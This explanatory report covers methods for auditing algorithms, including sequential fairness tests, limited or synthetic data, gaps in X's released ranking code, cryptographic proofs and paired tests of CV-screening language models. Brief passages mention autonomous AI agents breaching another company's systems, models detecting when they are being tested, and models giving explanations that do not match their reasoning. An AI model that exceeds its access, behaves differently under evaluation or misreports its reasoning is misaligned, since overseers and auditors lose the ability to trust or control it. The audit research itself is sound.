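A company may charge for queries or limit their number, so auditors have a reason to stop once they have enough evidence. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, developed a method that checks the evidence after every query. They allowed a fairness gap of up to 0.05 and a maximum of 4,000 queries.

Suppose after 200 queries, a model has approved 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The approval rates that best fit these results are 40% for men and 20% for women, which would be a violation. Among rates within the permitted gap, the best fit is about 32% for men and 27% for women. The observed decisions are about 15 times as likely under the first pair of rates as under the second. The method requires a ratio of 16 to report a violation, so the auditor keeps querying. With half as many people and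 the same approval rates, the ratio would have been about 4.

The researchers tested this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comparing results for men and women. The census data came from Adult, a standard research dataset, and a 2018 survey of California. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for the same type of model on each dataset. A raw score, or logit, is the number the model calculates before converting it to a score between 0 and 1.

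| Dataset and people compared | True gap | Decisions only | Scores from 0 to 1 | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 0.17 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California, everyone | 0.09 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| California, actual high earners | 0.02 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (inconclusive) |
| Adult, actual high earners | 0.08 | 2,751 (inconclusive) | 2,757 (inconclusive) | 2,512 (inconclusive) |

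In the first row, access to scores halved the number of queries, and raw scores reduced it further. But the distance between the gap and the limit mattered more than the level of access. An auditor who saw only decisions needed about 12 times as many queries for the model with a gap of 0.09 as for the one with a gap of 0.17, and a quarter of those longer audits still ended without a verdict. The number of queries also varied widely between runs. Where the average was 191, the standard deviation was 215, so a regulator could not safely cap audits at 191 queries.

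The last two rows compare only people who actually earned more than $50,000, so the auditor needs outcomes as well as decisions. Access to scores did not reliably help with this comparison. On the Adult data, the true gap of 0.08 was a violation, but an auditor who saw only decisions reported it in just 20% of runs and reached no conclusion in the rest. An ordinary test on all 3,362 available high earners detected it every time. Stopping early saves queries when a violation is large, but a strict limit on queries would leave many smaller violations undecided.

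The tests that use scores also compare groups' average scores rather than the decisions made about them. Suppose every man scores 0.45, while half of the women score 0.80 and the other half 0.10. Both groups average 0.45, but with a cut-off of 0.50, the model approves half of the women and none of the men. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat the score-based tests as proxies, and an auditor who uses one to save time should still confirm the result on decisions.

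### Incomplete and artificial data

Companies and public bodies may protect people's privacy by removing details from their records before sharing them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, to test how this affects the results. The auditors received totals for each group, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Although the auditors only had to compare groups, removing details or anonymising the individual records could greatly increase their errors.

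The research summary *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) explains that incomplete data are more likely to make a disparity look too small than too large. Auditors should therefore take a large disparity seriously even when the data are poor, although a small sample can still produce one by chance. Finding no disparity in such data is much weaker evidence that none exists.

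Synthetic data can cause a similar problem. A program learns the patterns in real records and generates records of invented people, which an organisation can share with less risk to privacy. But the program may miss patterns that affect few people. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 40% of all applicants but 75% of older women (30 of the 40 who applied). If the program reproduces the overall rate but misses the pattern for older women, an auditor using the synthetic records will find that the tool rejects about 40% of older women too.

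Some auditors already use synthetic data, and the consulting firm Deloitte has presented it as a workable tool. New York's hiring law lets auditors use test data, which can be synthetic, if an employer has too few historical records for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur point out that the rules give no guidance on how to generate synthetic data. Two auditors could therefore create different synthetic applicants to test the same tool and publish different impact ratios.

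Zaccour and colleagues had better results with totals protected by differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. If the noise changes the number of people selected by 3, the selection rate for a group of 1,000 changes by only 0.3 percentage points. But in New York's official example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and the same change would put the rate at 24% or 59% instead of 41%. An auditor who has only totals also can't investigate new questions, such as whether one job has a much worse ratio than the overall figure suggests.

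The researchers therefore want organisations to publish at least the totals and to let auditors analyse the real records in a secure environment. Casper and colleagues propose similar arrangements for models. Auditors could work at the company's offices, or run tests remotely without being able to copy the model. In another proposal, auditors would develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real ones. This would protect trade secrets, but if the company ran the tests, the auditor would again have to trust its answers.

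Auditors who work on site may also have limited access. After OpenAI's autonomous agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

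### What X's published code leaves out

An auditor who has a system's published source code may still lack parts that the code depends on. The social network X, formerly Twitter, released much of the code for its recommendation system in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, about 615,000 lines long. They started with the code that assembles a user's feed and traced each decision back to the data and components behind it. They found 13 places where running code relied on something X had not published.

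X's system uses a model to predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or engage with it in other ways. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to score the post. X published the code for this calculation but not the model, and all 30 weights in the release are set to zero. The real values are stored elsewhere.

An auditor who has a ranking system's code but not the weights it gives to likes and replies may be unable to tell which of two posts it would rank first. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, compared with 4% and 3% for post B. If likes and replies have equal weight, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. A document published in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With those weights, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.85, so B ranks higher.

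An auditor also can't tell from the code how much users gain by paying for a blue checkmark. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors with a checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other users. The 2025 version no longer applies those boosts, but the author's checkmark is still an input to the unpublished model. Bekavac and Mayer suggest measuring its effect with a paired test, which compares the model's scores for matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. This test requires access to the working model rather than more code.

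X's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam or low quality, and the published code contains a filter that removes posts labelled as spam. But X did not release Grok's instructions or the definitions of the labels, so outsiders cannot check whether they suit their purpose. Auditors would face the same problem if a city published the code for a welfare model but did not explain that the model's fraud label included honest mistakes.

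Code can also mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that are not defined anywhere in the 2025 release, all in old code that the current system never uses. An auditor who mistook these for further gaps could have accused X of practices it had already ended. The study does not cover the rewritten system that X published in January 2026, and outsiders cannot confirm that any published version is the one X runs.

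### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could solve part of this last problem without making a model public. *Trustless audits without revealing data or models*, a 2024 paper by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues that Goyal and colleagues cite, is part of the research on such methods, which generally combine a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof.

A company commits to its model and dataset by running them through a mathematical function and publishing the short code that results. Changing even one number in the model would change the code, so the company cannot secretly replace the model later. A zero-knowledge proof is a certificate that the company performed a stated calculation on the committed files and got a stated result. Anyone can check it without seeing the files.

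A hiring vendor could use these tools to prove that its committed model has an impact ratio of 0.91 on a committed set of applications. It could also attach a proof to each later decision, showing that the same model had made it. This would prevent the trick in Goyal and colleagues' second experiment, because the vendor could not produce a valid proof for an answer that belonged to someone else. Producing proofs takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method is harder to use with large models.

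A proof cannot show that the data are accurate or represent the right people. In the earlier example of a vendor screening for two jobs, job A had an impact ratio of 0.60 and job B had a ratio of 1.00. If the vendor left out job A's applicants before committing to the dataset, it could produce a valid proof that the ratio was 1.00. The proof would also be valid if the dataset contained mistyped ages, or if the model's target were a poor measure of job performance.

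An auditor can prevent some of this by supplying its own test applicants after the vendor has committed to a model. It needs an independent source, such as the employer's count of applicants, to check that a set of real applications is complete. Cryptography can then guarantee that the vendor did the calculation correctly, but somebody still has to do the three checks on the data.

### Testing language models that read CVs

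Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to assess CVs, and developers seldom disclose what they trained such models on. An auditor can still run a paired test by submitting two copies of a CV that differ only in the name. But a language model can assess the same CV differently from one run to the next, so a single pair is weaker evidence than it would be with a fixed scoring formula.

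Suppose a model has a 60% chance of recommending each of 200 borderline candidates, whatever the name. If the auditor submits each CV once with a man's name and once with a woman's, the two answers will differ in about 96 pairs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 200). Counting all of these as discrimination would be badly wrong, because they arise by chance and should favour men and women about equally often. If 60 favour the man and 36 favour the woman, that is evidence of bias, since chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large only about 2% of the time.

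The auditor also needs the exact instructions the employer gives the model, because a model asked to "find the best candidate" may behave differently from one asked to check for five listed skills. The audit's findings may stop being valid when the developer updates the model. Goyal and colleagues warn that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which is a reason to use real CVs, with the applicants' permission, rather than obviously invented ones.

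Language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them, according to Casper and colleagues, so an auditor can't rely on asking a model why it preferred one candidate. The researchers suggest looking inside the model instead. If an auditor cannot predict an applicant's sex from the model's internal values, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than a limited number of paired tests could provide. If the auditor can predict it, the model may still not use the information, so the auditor would need a paired test to find out whether sex affects who gets an interview.
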